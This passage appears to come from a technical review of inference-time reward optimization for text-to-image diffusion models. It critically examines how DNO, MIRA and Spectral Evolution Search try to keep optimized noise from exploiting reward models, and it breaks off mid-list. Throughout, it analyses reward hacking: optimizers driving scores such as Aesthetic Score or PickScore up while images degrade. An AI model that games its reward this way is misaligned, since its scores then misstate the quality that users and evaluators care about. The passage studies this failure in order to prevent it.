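To catch vectors like the all-ones one, Tang and colleagues cut $z$ into $m$ short pieces $z_i$ of $k$ values each and compute two statistics:

$$M_1=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_i\Big\|,\qquad M_2=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_i z_iz_i^\top-I\Big\|$$

For true Gaussian noise, the pieces average to nearly zero, and the average of $z_iz_i^\top$ is close to the identity matrix $I$ because the values within a piece are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Both statistics should therefore be small, and known results from high-dimensional statistics bound the probability of a large value.

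For $M_1$, each coordinate of the average is normal with variance $1/m$. If the average is longer than $M$, at least one of its $k$ coordinates must exceed $M/\sqrt k$ in size, and the probability of that falls off as $e^{-mM^2/2k}$. For $M_2$, the largest eigenvalue of the average matrix rarely exceeds $(1+\sqrt{k/m}+t)^2$, with a probability that falls off as $e^{-mt^2/2}$. Setting this eigenvalue equal to $1+M$ and solving for $t$ gives the second bound:

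$$p_1=\min\big\{2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\,1\big\}$$

$$p_2=\min\Big\{2\exp\Big(-\frac m2\max\big(\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\big)^2\Big),\,1\Big\}$$

(The paper prints "max" for the outer "min" in both formulas, which must be a slip, since the bounds could then never fall below 1.)

With the recommended $k=2$, the all-ones vector splits into 8,192 pairs. Their average is $(1,1)$, so $M_1=\sqrt2$ and $p_1=2e^{-4096}$. The two values in each pair are perfectly correlated, so $M_2=1$ and $p_2$ is about $2e^{-651}$. Either bound is small enough to reject the vector. For ordinary noise, both bounds are usually close to 1, so their logarithms are close to zero and the penalty has little effect.

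Shuffling the values of Gaussian noise gives equally probable Gaussian noise, so Tang and colleagues average the penalty over random permutations $\Pi$. The full objective is

$$\max_z\;r\big(M_\theta(z)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z))+\log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big]$$

They also define an indicator $P(z)$, the smallest value that either bound takes over 100 permutations, to measure how far the noise has drifted.

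The shuffling makes the test less sensitive to one chance arrangement, but it also discards all information about position. Sorting a genuine noise vector from its smallest value to its largest would produce a smooth ramp without changing the penalty. Genuine noise has, on average, equal power at every spatial frequency. The penalty does not check this, so it cannot detect noise that has become a coarse gradient or a fine grid while keeping a normal mix of values.

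After shuffling, the correlation test adds little, because the average product of two randomly paired values is close to the square of their overall mean. The penalty therefore mostly checks the mean and the variance. Tang and colleagues found that $k=2$ and $k=10$ worked better than $k=1$, which they attribute to the correlations, but changing $k$ also changes the strength of the penalty.

In the linear example above, if the push of length 10 raises some values and lowers others in equal measure, the mean doesn't change and the average squared value rises by only 0.6%, about half its usual random variation, so the penalty stays small. If the push raises every value equally, the mean shifts by 0.078, ten times its standard deviation, and the penalty becomes large. The method should therefore work best against rewards that push most of the noise values in the same direction.

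### Brightness and darkness

Tang and colleagues first tested the penalty on rewards that contradict the prompt. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps and asked for a black animal while rewarding the average brightness of the pixels, or for a white animal while rewarding darkness. Without the penalty, a "black duck" looked blue by about gradient step 20, when $P(z)$ had already fallen almost to zero, and was white after 50 steps.

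They ran each version with 1,000 random seeds, setting $\gamma=1$. They measured how far the images had strayed using $P(z)$, CLIP score, and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model. All three stayed higher with the penalty throughout the optimization, and the reward rose only slightly more slowly.

A slower optimizer will always look safer at a given step, so it is fairer to compare images at equal reward. Tang and colleagues show two such pairs, a black rabbit and a white chicken. In both, the animal in the penalized image stays closer to the requested color, and the background changes instead, becoming almost purely bright or dark. Two selected pairs are weak evidence, but they agree with the averages.

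These experiments provide little evidence about high-frequency artifacts. Average brightness is the lowest spatial frequency component of an image, and the reward is an exact formula with no learned weaknesses for an adversarial pattern to exploit. The white duck might also be a natural picture of a duck. The problem was that the reward did not depend on the prompt, and the penalty helped the generator keep following the prompt.

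### Preference rewards

In the second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues optimized Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, with a weaker penalty of $\gamma=0.1$, and used the other two scores as a cross-reward check. The penalty made less difference than it had for brightness. It was most useful with Aesthetic Score, where it kept HPSv2 and PickScore from declining without slowing the optimization. But all three scores are built on CLIP, so this check would not reveal a weakness they share.

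Even without the penalty, $P(z)$ fell much more slowly than it had for brightness. Tang and colleagues conclude that these rewards are less prone to out-of-distribution hacking, and suggest that Aesthetic Score itself gives unnatural images lower scores. Eyring and colleagues suspected instead that Aesthetic Score is especially easy to hack. $P(z)$ may also have fallen slowly because a learned reward pushes different noise values in different directions, which barely changes $P(z)$. A high $P(z)$ is therefore weak evidence that the images are free of reward hacking, and later researchers did find reward hacking in DNO's images.

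The scores are another reason for doubt. The table compares penalized DNO at different time budgets per image. HPSv2 scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| AlignProp, after about 12 hours of training | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |
| DNO, 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO, 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
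| DNO, 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| DNO, 10 minutes | 10.68 | 0.354 | 25.16 |

Tang and colleagues present these as state-of-the-art results that need no fine-tuning. Aesthetic Score predicts ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, but the average after ten minutes is above 10. The predictor must be extrapolating, because no image in its training data can have been rated that high. The images may still look good, but a score above 10 isn't evidence that they do, and the study includes no human ratings to check. ReNO's 50 steps moved Aesthetic Score by only about a tenth of a point, which may partly explain why its gains held up with human judges.

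### Rewards without a gradient

DNO can also optimize rewards that have no usable gradient, such as the size of an image after JPEG compression. The generator is still differentiable, so only the reward's part of the gradient has to be estimated. One way is to add small random changes to the pixels and measure how the reward changes. Tang and colleagues tested this on Aesthetic Score, treating it as a black box, and found that it worked poorly. They attribute this to the pixel noise, which produces images the scorer wasn't meant to judge.

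Their better method perturbs the noise and lets the generator turn the perturbation into a change in the image:

$$H(x)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\big(r(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi))-r(x)\big)\big(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi)-x\big)\Big]$$

Here $x=M_\theta(z)$ is the current image, $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $\mu$ is a small number. Tang and colleagues say that $H$ approximates the reward gradient up to a constant. That is not quite right. If $J$ is the derivative of the image with respect to the noise, then for small $\mu$ the image changes by about $\mu J\xi$ and the reward by about $\mu\,\nabla r^\top J\xi$. Multiplying the two and averaging over $\xi$ gives

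$$H(x)\approx\mu^2JJ^\top\nabla_x r$$

The matrix $JJ^\top$ amplifies changes that the generator produces easily and suppresses those it rarely produces, so the estimate is a filtered version of the reward gradient. If the reward model is oversensitive to a texture that the generator rarely draws, the filter should remove most of that texture from the gradient. With equal computing time per step, this estimator raised the reward faster than the pixel-based one on both JPEG size and Aesthetic Score, and reached a higher final reward. On Aesthetic Score, the true gradient still needed far fewer steps.

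## Constraining the image distribution instead of the noise

DNO's penalty keeps the noise statistically ordinary, which is meant to keep the image ordinary too. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh et al., 2025) argues that this is not enough. In its opening example, DNO optimized Aesthetic Score for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", and the resulting image scored highly but did not show a fly. Aesthetic Score does not depend on the prompt, so the reward gave DNO no reason to keep the fly.

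MIRA also optimizes the noise of a frozen generator. Its penalty is meant to keep the images close to what the base model would have made from the original noise, but as computed, it is a much looser constraint.

### Nearby noise and nearby images

MIRA's Proposition 1 states that closeness in noise space does not imply closeness between the resulting distributions of images. A single starting noise $z$ can lead to many images because the sampler adds fresh noise along the way. The proof replaces denoising with a simple linear process that starts at $x_T=z$:

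$$x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\quad|\theta|>1$$

For two starting noises $z_1$ and $z_2$, the KL divergence between the outcomes is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}(z_1-z_2)^2$$

Since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the divergence, and no single bound works for every possible model. But for any given $\theta$, the divergence shrinks to zero as the two noises approach each other. It can also be small when the process amplifies differences a lot. With $\theta=1.1$, $\sigma=1$ and 50 steps, noises 0.1 apart lead to average outcomes about 12 apart, but the divergence is only 0.001 because the process also amplifies the fresh noise, giving the outcomes a standard deviation of about 256.

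Zhai and colleagues also show that tiny changes to the noise can produce very different images from the same prompt. That alone is not a failure, because drawing new noise also produces a different image, usually one that follows the prompt about as well.

More importantly, DNO's penalty does not limit the distance between two noise vectors. It checks whether the noise looks like a random draw, and two independent draws are far apart. The proposition therefore does not show that constraints on the noise must fail, and a constraint on the whole distribution of noise does carry over to the images. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, point out that passing two distributions through the same generator $g$ cannot increase the KL divergence between them:

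$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(q)\,\|\,g(p_0)\big)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the ordinary noise distribution, $q$ is the changed one, and $g(p_0)$ and $g(q)$ are the resulting distributions of images. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that if the generator adds no fresh noise, reweighting the starting noise distribution by the exponential of the scaled reward gives exactly the reward-tilted distribution of images.

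DNO's penalty is much weaker than a constraint on the whole distribution. As the earlier linear example showed, it can fail to penalize a push of length 10. If every noise vector gets the same push, the KL divergence from the original noise is $10^2/2=50$, so a penalty on that divergence would penalize the push. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) uses such a penalty to train a network that corrects the noise. The paper proves that the divergence is at most the average squared length of the corrections, suitably scaled.

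### The loss

MIRA's ideal loss is the negative reward plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the images from the optimized noise $z$ and those from the original noise $z_0$. That divergence is intractable, so the method uses a surrogate:

$$\mathcal L(z)=-r(x_0,c)+\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\sigma_t^2\big(\|s(x_t|z_0,c)\|^2-\|s(x_t|z,c)\|^2\big)\Big]$$

The first term favors images with higher reward scores. In the second, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at step $t$. The function $s$ is the model's score function, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the partly denoised image $x_t$, and is unrelated to the reward score.

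The derivation starts from an inequality: the divergence between two distributions of final images is at most the divergence between the denoising paths that produce them. *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) uses the same inequality to bound the error of a trained diffusion model. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, so its log-probability is $-\|x_t-\mu\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient is $s=-(x_t-\mu)/\sigma_t^2$, so the log-probability equals $-\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2/2$ plus the same constant. Summing over the steps and subtracting the total for $z_0$ from the total for $z$ gives the surrogate, apart from a factor of one half that $\beta$ can absorb.

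The algorithm works as follows:

1. draw noise $z_0$, generate an image, and record $S_0$, the sum of $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ along its path
2. generate an image from the current noise $z$, and compute its reward $r$ and its own sum $S$
3. change $z$ by a gradient step that lowers $-r+\beta(S_0-S)$
4. repeat steps 2 and 3, 50 times in the experiments

### What the surrogate measures

A KL divergence is never negative, but $S_0-S$ is negative whenever $S$ exceeds $S_0$. Because $S_0$ is a constant, the algorithm in effect maximizes $r+\beta S$. Nothing pulls $z$ back towards $z_0$, and any change that increases $S$ lowers the loss, even after the penalty has become negative. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge small negative values in their measurements and attribute them to the limited number of samples, but the quantity in the algorithm could be negative even with more samples.

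A value near zero doesn't guarantee much either. Suppose that at one step the score function is $(3,4)$ on the original path and $(5,0)$ on the new one. Both vectors have length 5, so the surrogate is zero, although the squared distance between them is 20. The exact divergence between paths depends on such squared distances, as the derivation in *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) shows. The two quantities are related by

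$$\|s_0\|^2-\|s\|^2=\|s_0-s\|^2+2\,s^\top(s_0-s)$$

The last term averages to zero over many random paths that start from $z$ if both score functions are evaluated at the same points. MIRA's algorithm instead evaluates $s_0$ on the original path and $s$ on the new one, so the term may not average to zero.

Another problem is that the experiments, like DNO, optimize the noise injected at every step as well as the starting noise. Once all the noise is fixed, each $z$ gives exactly one image, and the KL divergence between two different single images is infinite, so no finite surrogate can be an upper bound on it. In this setting, the derivation's formula for $s$ also reduces $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ to the squared length of the noise injected at step $t$. The supposed constraint on the images would then constrain the length of the noise instead, and would favor longer noise.

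Zhai and colleagues may instead compute $s$ from the network's noise prediction, as is common for diffusion models, but their derivation does not cover that quantity. They leave a formal analysis of how tight the surrogate is to future work, so whether MIRA works has to be tested by experiment.

### Rewards and preferences

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 denoising steps and prompts naming one of 45 animals. MIRA and DNO each took about five minutes per image. The table shows the average reward each method achieved when optimizing for it, and how often GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, preferred MIRA's image to DNO's. Best of 50 generates 50 images and keeps the one with the highest reward.

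| Reward optimized | Base model | Best of 50 | DNO | MIRA | MIRA preferred to DNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.367 | 6.111 | 9.044 | 5.646 | 80.0% |
| HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.321 | 0.287 | 0.285 | – |
| PickScore | 20.390 | 21.365 | 25.568 | 21.161 | – |
| Brightness | −0.123 | 0.105 | 0.945 | 0.805 | 77.8% |
| Darkness | 0.087 | 0.353 | 1.044 | 0.894 | 64.4% |

On prompts with two animals, or an animal and an object, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DNO in 58% to 78% of comparisons. It also preferred MIRA to six other methods in almost every test. But GPT-4o was told to avoid overly vibrant colors, extreme sharpening and completely black or white images. These faults are typical of over-optimized images, so the instructions favored methods that optimize less aggressively.

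Zhai and colleagues asked 100 volunteers which of two images they would rather get for the prompt, leaving them to weigh faithfulness against looks. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Aesthetic Score as the reward, MIRA won 80.30% of comparisons with DNO, counting each "neither" or "both" as half a win. With Stable Diffusion XL and HPSv2, it won only 55.75%. On SDXL-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, it won 63.35% of comparisons with ReNO.

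When the reward was Aesthetic Score, people clearly preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, but MIRA had hardly raised the score. It gained 0.28 points over the base model, compared with 3.68 for DNO. Best of 50 gained 0.74 points in about a third of the time, without using a gradient, and it also beat MIRA on HPSv2 and PickScore. None of the human studies compared MIRA with the base model, but GPT-4o did and chose MIRA's images 60% of the time for Aesthetic Score. With 45 prompts, that is 27 wins to 18, which could easily be chance. DNO won only 42% of its comparisons with the base model, so optimization may have made its images slightly worse.

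Brightness and darkness are a better test because MIRA achieved roughly 85% of DNO's gain on both. GPT-4o still preferred MIRA's images to DNO's, and it preferred them to the base model's about 90% of the time. This suggests that the penalty does more than stop the optimizer early, at least for simple rewards, though GPT-4o's instructions probably account for some of the margin.

With the same computing time, MIRA also did well against methods that select among several partly denoised images. The exception was DAS, which GPT-4o preferred to MIRA in 62% of comparisons for Aesthetic Score.

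### Drift as optimization continues

Zhai and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises from drift in the distribution of images. Over the 50 optimization steps, DNO's drift grew substantially while MIRA's stayed near zero. However, they measured drift with the same surrogate that MIRA penalizes, so MIRA's low value mostly shows that the optimization kept the penalty small.

CMMD, which measures the distance between two sets of images using CLIP features, is a more independent check. The distance from 900 base-model images was 0.281 for DNO's images and 0.063 for MIRA's. MIRA's images also matched their prompts better, with a CLIP score (multiplied by 100) of 25.96 against DNO's 22.96. Both results fit the drift explanation, but any method that changes the images very little should also produce them.

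Comparing the methods at equal reward would distinguish these possibilities, for instance by stopping DNO when its Aesthetic Score reaches 5.65. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this kind of comparison for models whose weights change during training. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar reward hacking once they reached comparable rewards. MIRA may behave differently because it keeps the weights fixed. In its tests with the darkness reward, a larger $\beta$ lowered the reward and raised the CLIP score, and Zhai and colleagues note that early stopping has the same effect.

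They also found that DNO's Aesthetic Score rose with the number of denoising steps, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. They call DNO's rise a hallmark of reward hacking, but each extra step gives the optimizer another noise vector to adjust, which should raise the reward whether or not the images get worse.

Staying close to the base model is not always desirable either. Tang and colleagues point out that users sometimes want extremely dark or bright backgrounds, which base models struggle to produce from a prompt alone.

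### Rewards without a gradient

MIRA-DPO is a variant for rewards that have no usable gradient. It generates two images from separate noise vectors and uses the reward only to decide which image wins. With $D=S_0-S$ for each image, it then changes both vectors to lower

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(D_{\text{winner}}-D_{\text{loser}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. This loss is based on direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred outputs more probable. But lowering it increases $D$ for the winner, and $D$ is the very quantity that MIRA penalizes as drift. The reward decides which vector moves in which direction, while the directions themselves come from the surrogate.

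Zhai and colleagues tested the variant on generating images that compress well as JPEGs, with a blue pig and a yellow rabbit as examples. DNO's images became nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's kept the animals recognizable. Two examples are too few to show that the loss reliably improves compression.

### Failures at low frequencies

Most of the failures MIRA is meant to prevent are not high-frequency artifacts. Under the darkness reward, DNO turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black. The darkening is mainly a low-frequency change, as oversaturation often is, so a filter that removed fine texture would not have restored the cat. A missing cat or fly is a change of content and layout. Zhai and colleagues also describe a loss of detail in DNO's images, which is the opposite of added grain.

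MIRA's own images under this reward must also be very dark. Tang and colleagues define darkness as the negative of the average pixel value. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as the rewards in the table suggest, an average darkness of 0.894 means the images average about 5% of full brightness. At that level, a pure white cat on a pure black background could cover only about 5% of the picture.

Fine texture may still have played a part, since Zhai and colleagues mention unnatural textures in DNO's images, but they did not measure a frequency spectrum. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* attributes reward hacking to "non-semantic noise patterns". Its method optimizes the vectors that represent an empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, instead of the noise. The optimizer then has no direct control over coarse or fine patterns, so better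 images would not show which kind had caused the problem.

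## Searching only low-frequency noise

Zhai and colleagues found mostly coarse failures in DNO's images, such as blackened pictures and missing animals, and they describe hacked images in general as high in contrast or oversaturated. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) blame fine texture instead. They argue that reward models are "hypersensitive" to high frequencies, that gradient ascent follows high-frequency directions because they are the steepest, and that the resulting images are adversarial examples. Their method, SES, changes only the coarsest part of the starting noise and uses no gradients.

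### DNO's images on Stable Diffusion XL

Ye and colleagues ran DNO on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with PickScore as the reward, and show four images as the optimization proceeds. Their PickScores were:

| | Start | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 21.81 | 23.63 | 23.82 | 23.82 | 23.96 | 24.22 | 25.07 |
| Image 2 | 23.46 | 24.97 | 25.54 | 24.43 | 25.10 | 25.56 | 26.83 |
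| Image 3 | 22.53 | 25.26 | 26.05 | 25.69 | 26.07 | 25.88 | 25.57 |
| Image 4 | 22.85 | 24.34 | 25.36 | 25.49 | 25.92 | 26.54 | 26.64 |

These gains are large. Under PickScore's training loss, the first image's rise of 3.26 points implies that people would prefer the final version to the original about 96% of the time. But as the steps went on, Ye and colleagues saw unnatural noise patterns appear in textured regions, and the images eventually collapsed. They add that DNO's probability penalty did not solve the problem.

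This is good evidence that PickScore can rise while an image gets worse, but weaker evidence that the added texture is high-frequency. Ye and colleagues judged the texture by eye and report no frequency spectrum of the hacked images. They also don't report how any other reward scored these images. They left DNO out of their main comparison because they considered its image quality too unstable, so there is no average score for DNO on the prompts they used to test SES.

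### How SES searches

SES splits the starting noise with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine variation while preserving the location of each. The default, the simplest wavelet, divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and replaces each with one scaled average and three differences. Applying the same operation to the averages gives a coarser level.

SDXL's latent for a 1024-by-1024 image has $4\times128\times128=65{,}536$ values. After four levels of the transform, each coarse value is the sum of a 16-by-16 block divided by 16, which leaves $4\times8\times8=256$ coarse values. The transform preserves lengths and angles, so the coarse values are still independent standard normal values. Raising one coarse value by 1 raises every latent value in its block by 1/16. SES keeps the transform's other 65,280 values fixed at their original random draw.

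It then searches the 256 values with the cross-entropy method, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly samples candidates and moves toward the best ones:

1. start with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 for each coarse value
2. draw ten candidates, combine each with the frozen fine values, and generate the ten images
3. score the images and keep the five best candidates found so far
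4. set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the five best
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then draw the final noise from the distribution

By default, the search scores 200 images over 20 rounds. Because it uses only the scores, it works with rewards that have no gradient. For example, Ye and colleagues used it to maximize ratings from a vision-language model told to judge images as a photographer or a graphic designer would.

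Their claim that freezing the fine values "physically precludes" high-frequency adversarial examples is too strong. Each latent cell decodes to an 8-by-8 block of pixels, so the finest wave the latent grid can hold has a period of 16 pixels. The decoder produces any finer detail, and a smooth change in the latent can alter that detail. The coarse values also affect what the picture shows, and a gravel path has more fine texture than a clear sky. SES cannot set fine noise values individually, but the images it finds can still contain any texture that the generator draws.

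### Results and ablation

Ye and colleagues compared SES with several other gradient-free methods at a budget of 200 scored images. The simplest was best of 200, which generates 200 random images and keeps the one with the highest score. Each row below is a separate experiment that optimized only the reward listed.

| Reward | SDXL | Best of 200 | SES | FLUX.1-dev | Best of 200 | SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
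| CLIP score × 100 | 32.07 | 43.30 | 43.53 | 33.26 | 39.50 | 40.18 |
| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 23.97 | 22.00 | 23.17 | 23.35 |
| HPSv2 × 100 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 | 28.08 | 30.10 | 30.68 |
| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.19 | 6.80 | 7.03 |

SES had the highest average in every experiment on SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. Its gains were only 2% to 18% larger than those from best of 200 on SDXL, but 11% to 38% larger on FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a particle method that copies promising images partway through denoising did slightly better than SES on CLIP score and Aesthetic Score. The advantage of SES over best of N grew with the budget. On SDXL with Aesthetic Score, SES was still improving at 1,000 scored images, while best of N had largely leveled off after 200.

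Ye and colleagues cut the search time by about 85% by scoring rough four-step versions of the SDXL images instead of full ones. The search still beat the other methods under the same conditions.

For the ablation, they optimized Aesthetic Score on SDXL and changed one part of SES at a time.

| Version | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|
| Default (coarse values, level 4) | 6.49 |
| Fine values only | 5.84 |
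| All values | 5.96 |
| Random directions, as many as the default has coarse values | 5.66 |
| Level 2 (4,096 coarse values) | 6.38 |
| Level 6 (16 coarse values) | 6.29 |
| Random search over the coarse values | 6.28 |

The comparison with random directions is the most useful because both versions search the same number of dimensions. The gap of 0.83 therefore shows that coarse noise gives the search more control over the score. Searching only 16 coarse values was enough to reach a score of 6.29.

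The poor result for searching all values is weaker evidence about frequency. That search scored 5.96, well below the 6.35 of best of 200, which also leaves every value free. The evolutionary algorithm seems to work poorly in 65,536 dimensions with only ten candidates per round. Random search over the coarse values scored 6.28, which was also no better than best of 200. The benefit therefore comes from combining a small, influential set of values with an algorithm that learns from earlier rounds.

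Searching only the fine values gave a score of 5.84, still well above the 5.22 of ordinary SDXL images, so fine noise has some effect on the score. If a reward model is hypersensitive to high frequencies, one would look for grain in the images from this search, but Ye and colleagues report only their scores.

### The cross-reward check

Ye and colleagues also tested whether SES hacks its rewards. They optimized each of the five scores in turn and measured the other four. SES generally beat the other methods on the scores it had not optimized, which the researchers call compelling evidence that the images really improved.

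The check is reasonable evidence, with the usual weakness that four of the five scores depend on CLIP. It also compares SES only with other gradient-free methods, which may not hack much. For example, taking the best of $N$ random images shifts the image distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or about 4.3 for $N=200$, while the uniform push of length 10 discussed earlier had a divergence of 50.

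Weak optimization alone does not explain SES's clean images, though. SES raised PickScore on SDXL by an average of 2.81, about as much as DNO had on its four images by step 25. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and the DNO images started from higher scores. Still, this gain makes SES a better test than MIRA's experiments with Aesthetic Score, where the reward hardly rose.

### Why coarse noise has more influence

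Ye and colleagues explain the advantage of coarse noise with a simplified model of generation. Write the partly denoised latent as $x_t=\alpha x_0+\sigma x_T$, where $x_0$ is the clean latent and $x_T$ the starting noise. During generation, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0. The noise has a power of 1 at every spatial frequency $f$, while the power of clean latents falls as

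$$P(f)\propto f^{-\beta}$$

For natural images, $\beta$ is about 2. For SDXL's latents, Ye and colleagues measured about 1.29, since the encoder partly evens out the spectrum.

They assume that the denoiser handles each frequency separately and acts as the best linear filter, known as a Wiener filter. How much of each frequency it keeps depends on the share of the power that comes from the image:

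$$W=\frac{\alpha^2P}{\alpha^2P+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau$ for progress through generation, a small change $\xi$ at frequency $f$ then evolves as

$$\frac{d\ln\xi}{d\tau}=(1-W)\frac{d\ln\sigma}{d\tau}+W\frac{d\ln\alpha}{d\tau}$$

While noise dominates, $W$ is near 0 and the change shrinks with the noise. Once the image dominates, $W$ is near 1 and the change grows with the image. Coarse structure emerges from the noise first, so coarse changes spend less time shrinking.

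The right-hand side is half the rate of change of $\ln(\alpha^2P+\sigma^2)$. That logarithm goes from 0 at the start to $\ln P$ at the end, so the total gain is

$$G(f)=\sqrt{P(f)}\;\propto\;f^{-\beta/2}$$

Ye and colleagues derive the same formula by treating $W$ as a sudden switch from 0 to 1. The formula also makes sense without calculus, because a linear process that turns noise of power 1 into latents of power $P$ must multiply each component by $\sqrt P$.

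At $\beta=1$, a component with eight times the frequency of the coarse one has $8^{-1/2}\approx0.35$ times the gain. This ratio is 0.26 at the measured $\beta=1.29$ and 0.125 at $\beta=2$.

To test the prediction, Ye and colleagues split the spectrum into eight bands, added a change of length 1 to SDXL's starting noise in each band, and averaged the effects over 100 prompts. The gain fell steadily with frequency and closely followed a power law. These changes were very small compared with the starting noise, which has a length of about $\sqrt{65{,}536}=256$, and a linear model should work best for small changes.

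*A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) also found that coarse noise controls layout. It trained a network to adjust the starting noise so that the generator would produce good images without classifier-free guidance. The network mostly added weak low-frequency components, which varied with the prompt and acted as a rough layout.

### What the model implies for gradient ascent

The theory creates a problem for the high-frequency explanation. If fine noise barely affects the image, it is unclear how DNO could ruin an image by changing that noise.

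The problem gets worse once the gradient itself is considered. Let $a(f)$ be the reward gradient with respect to the finished latent at frequency $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the starting noise is $G(f)\,a(f)$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the noise by $\eta Ga$, and the generator multiplies that change by $G$ again:

$$\Delta x_0(f)=\eta\,G(f)^2\,a(f)$$

The linear model implies that gradient ascent on the noise favors coarse changes twice over, though this is an inference and not a published result. For an equally large reward gradient, a component with eight times the frequency moves one eighth as far at $\beta=1$, and about one fifteenth as far at $\beta=1.29$.

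Natural latents also have less fine detail, so a smaller change to it may still stand out. At $\beta=1$, the finer component normally has 0.35 times the amplitude of the coarse one. The reward gradient would have to be about 2.8 times as large at the higher frequency for both components to change by the same proportion, and eight times as large for them to change by the same absolute amount.

There are also more fine components than coarse ones. In a two-dimensional spectrum, a ring of fixed width contains eight times as many components at eight times the frequency. Each component adds $\eta G^2a^2$ to the reward, so if the gradient is equally large everywhere and $\beta=1$, the fine ring adds as much reward as the coarse one. High frequencies could therefore account for much of the rise in the score, but each fine component barely changes, so this would not explain visible damage to the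 picture.

Visible high-frequency damage needs something more, and there are at least three candidates.

Ye and colleagues assume that the reward gradient is much larger at high frequencies, but they did not measure it. The earlier studies of image classifiers disagree about which frequencies matter most, and none of them tested PickScore.

**Noise injected late.** Tang and colleagues also optimized the injected noise. When the sampler adds fresh noise at full strength, the linear model gives a late change a gain proportional to

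$$\frac{\alpha P}{\alpha^2P+\sigma^2}$$

If a coarse component has $P=1$ and a component at eight times its frequency has $P=1/8$, their gains at a late step with $\alpha^2=0.9$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$ are 0.95 and 0.56. A gradient step on that noise moves the fine component about 0.35 times as far as the coarse one, instead of one eighth as far. The two distances become nearly equal as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

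**Nonlinear effects.** The linear model describes small changes, but DNO can make large ones. If the fine noise acquires a regular pattern, the denoiser may keep it as part of the picture. In a long run, the reward may also level off along coarse directions first, so that the slower changes in fine texture become as large. DNO's optimizer, Adam, may add fine variation too, because its first step, like many attacks on classifiers, keeps little more than the sign of each value's gradient.

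These candidate explanations point to different causes, though both could produce the same grain. A larger reward gradient would be a flaw in the reward model, as Ye and colleagues suppose. Patterned noise that confuses the denoiser would instead be a form of drift.

### Imperceptible patterns and visible collapse

Ye and colleagues call the artifacts imperceptible, but also say that they lead to visible artifacts and "texture collapse". Their appendix describes the patterns more loosely, as imperceptible or incomprehensible to people.

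Both descriptions could apply at different stages. Early on, many changes that are each too faint to see can raise the score, and with more steps they can build up into visible grain. The DNO scores are compatible with this, since on average more than half of the total gain came in the first five steps. But that early gain could equally have come from real improvements in the picture.

An adversarial change that people cannot see would raise PickScore without visibly altering the image. If DNO could always find such changes, its images would have inflated scores but normal textures. The visible damage therefore means either that faint changes were not enough to keep raising the score, or that the generator could not produce a high-reward pattern without altering the image in other ways.

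The distinction between small and large changes also applies to the starting noise. Ye and colleagues found that high-frequency changes of length 1 had a negligible visual effect, but this is little evidence of what happens when an optimizer moves the noise much further.

### Separating gradients from frequencies

Unlike DNO, SES uses no gradients, leaves the high-frequency noise unchanged, searches only 256 values, and does not optimize the noise injected during sampling. Any of these differences could explain its cleaner images.

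Searching fewer values would weaken an adversarial attack even if their frequency made no difference. If the reward were linear in the noise and equally sensitive to all 65,536 values, moving a fixed distance in the best direction would raise the reward only one sixteenth as much with 256 values free as with all of them free, because $\sqrt{256/65{,}536}=1/16$. The same would hold for a search restricted to any 256 directions, coarse or fine.

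A direct test would run gradient ascent on the starting noise alone, with the same reward and four different sets of free directions:

- all 65,536 values
- the 256 coarse values that SES uses
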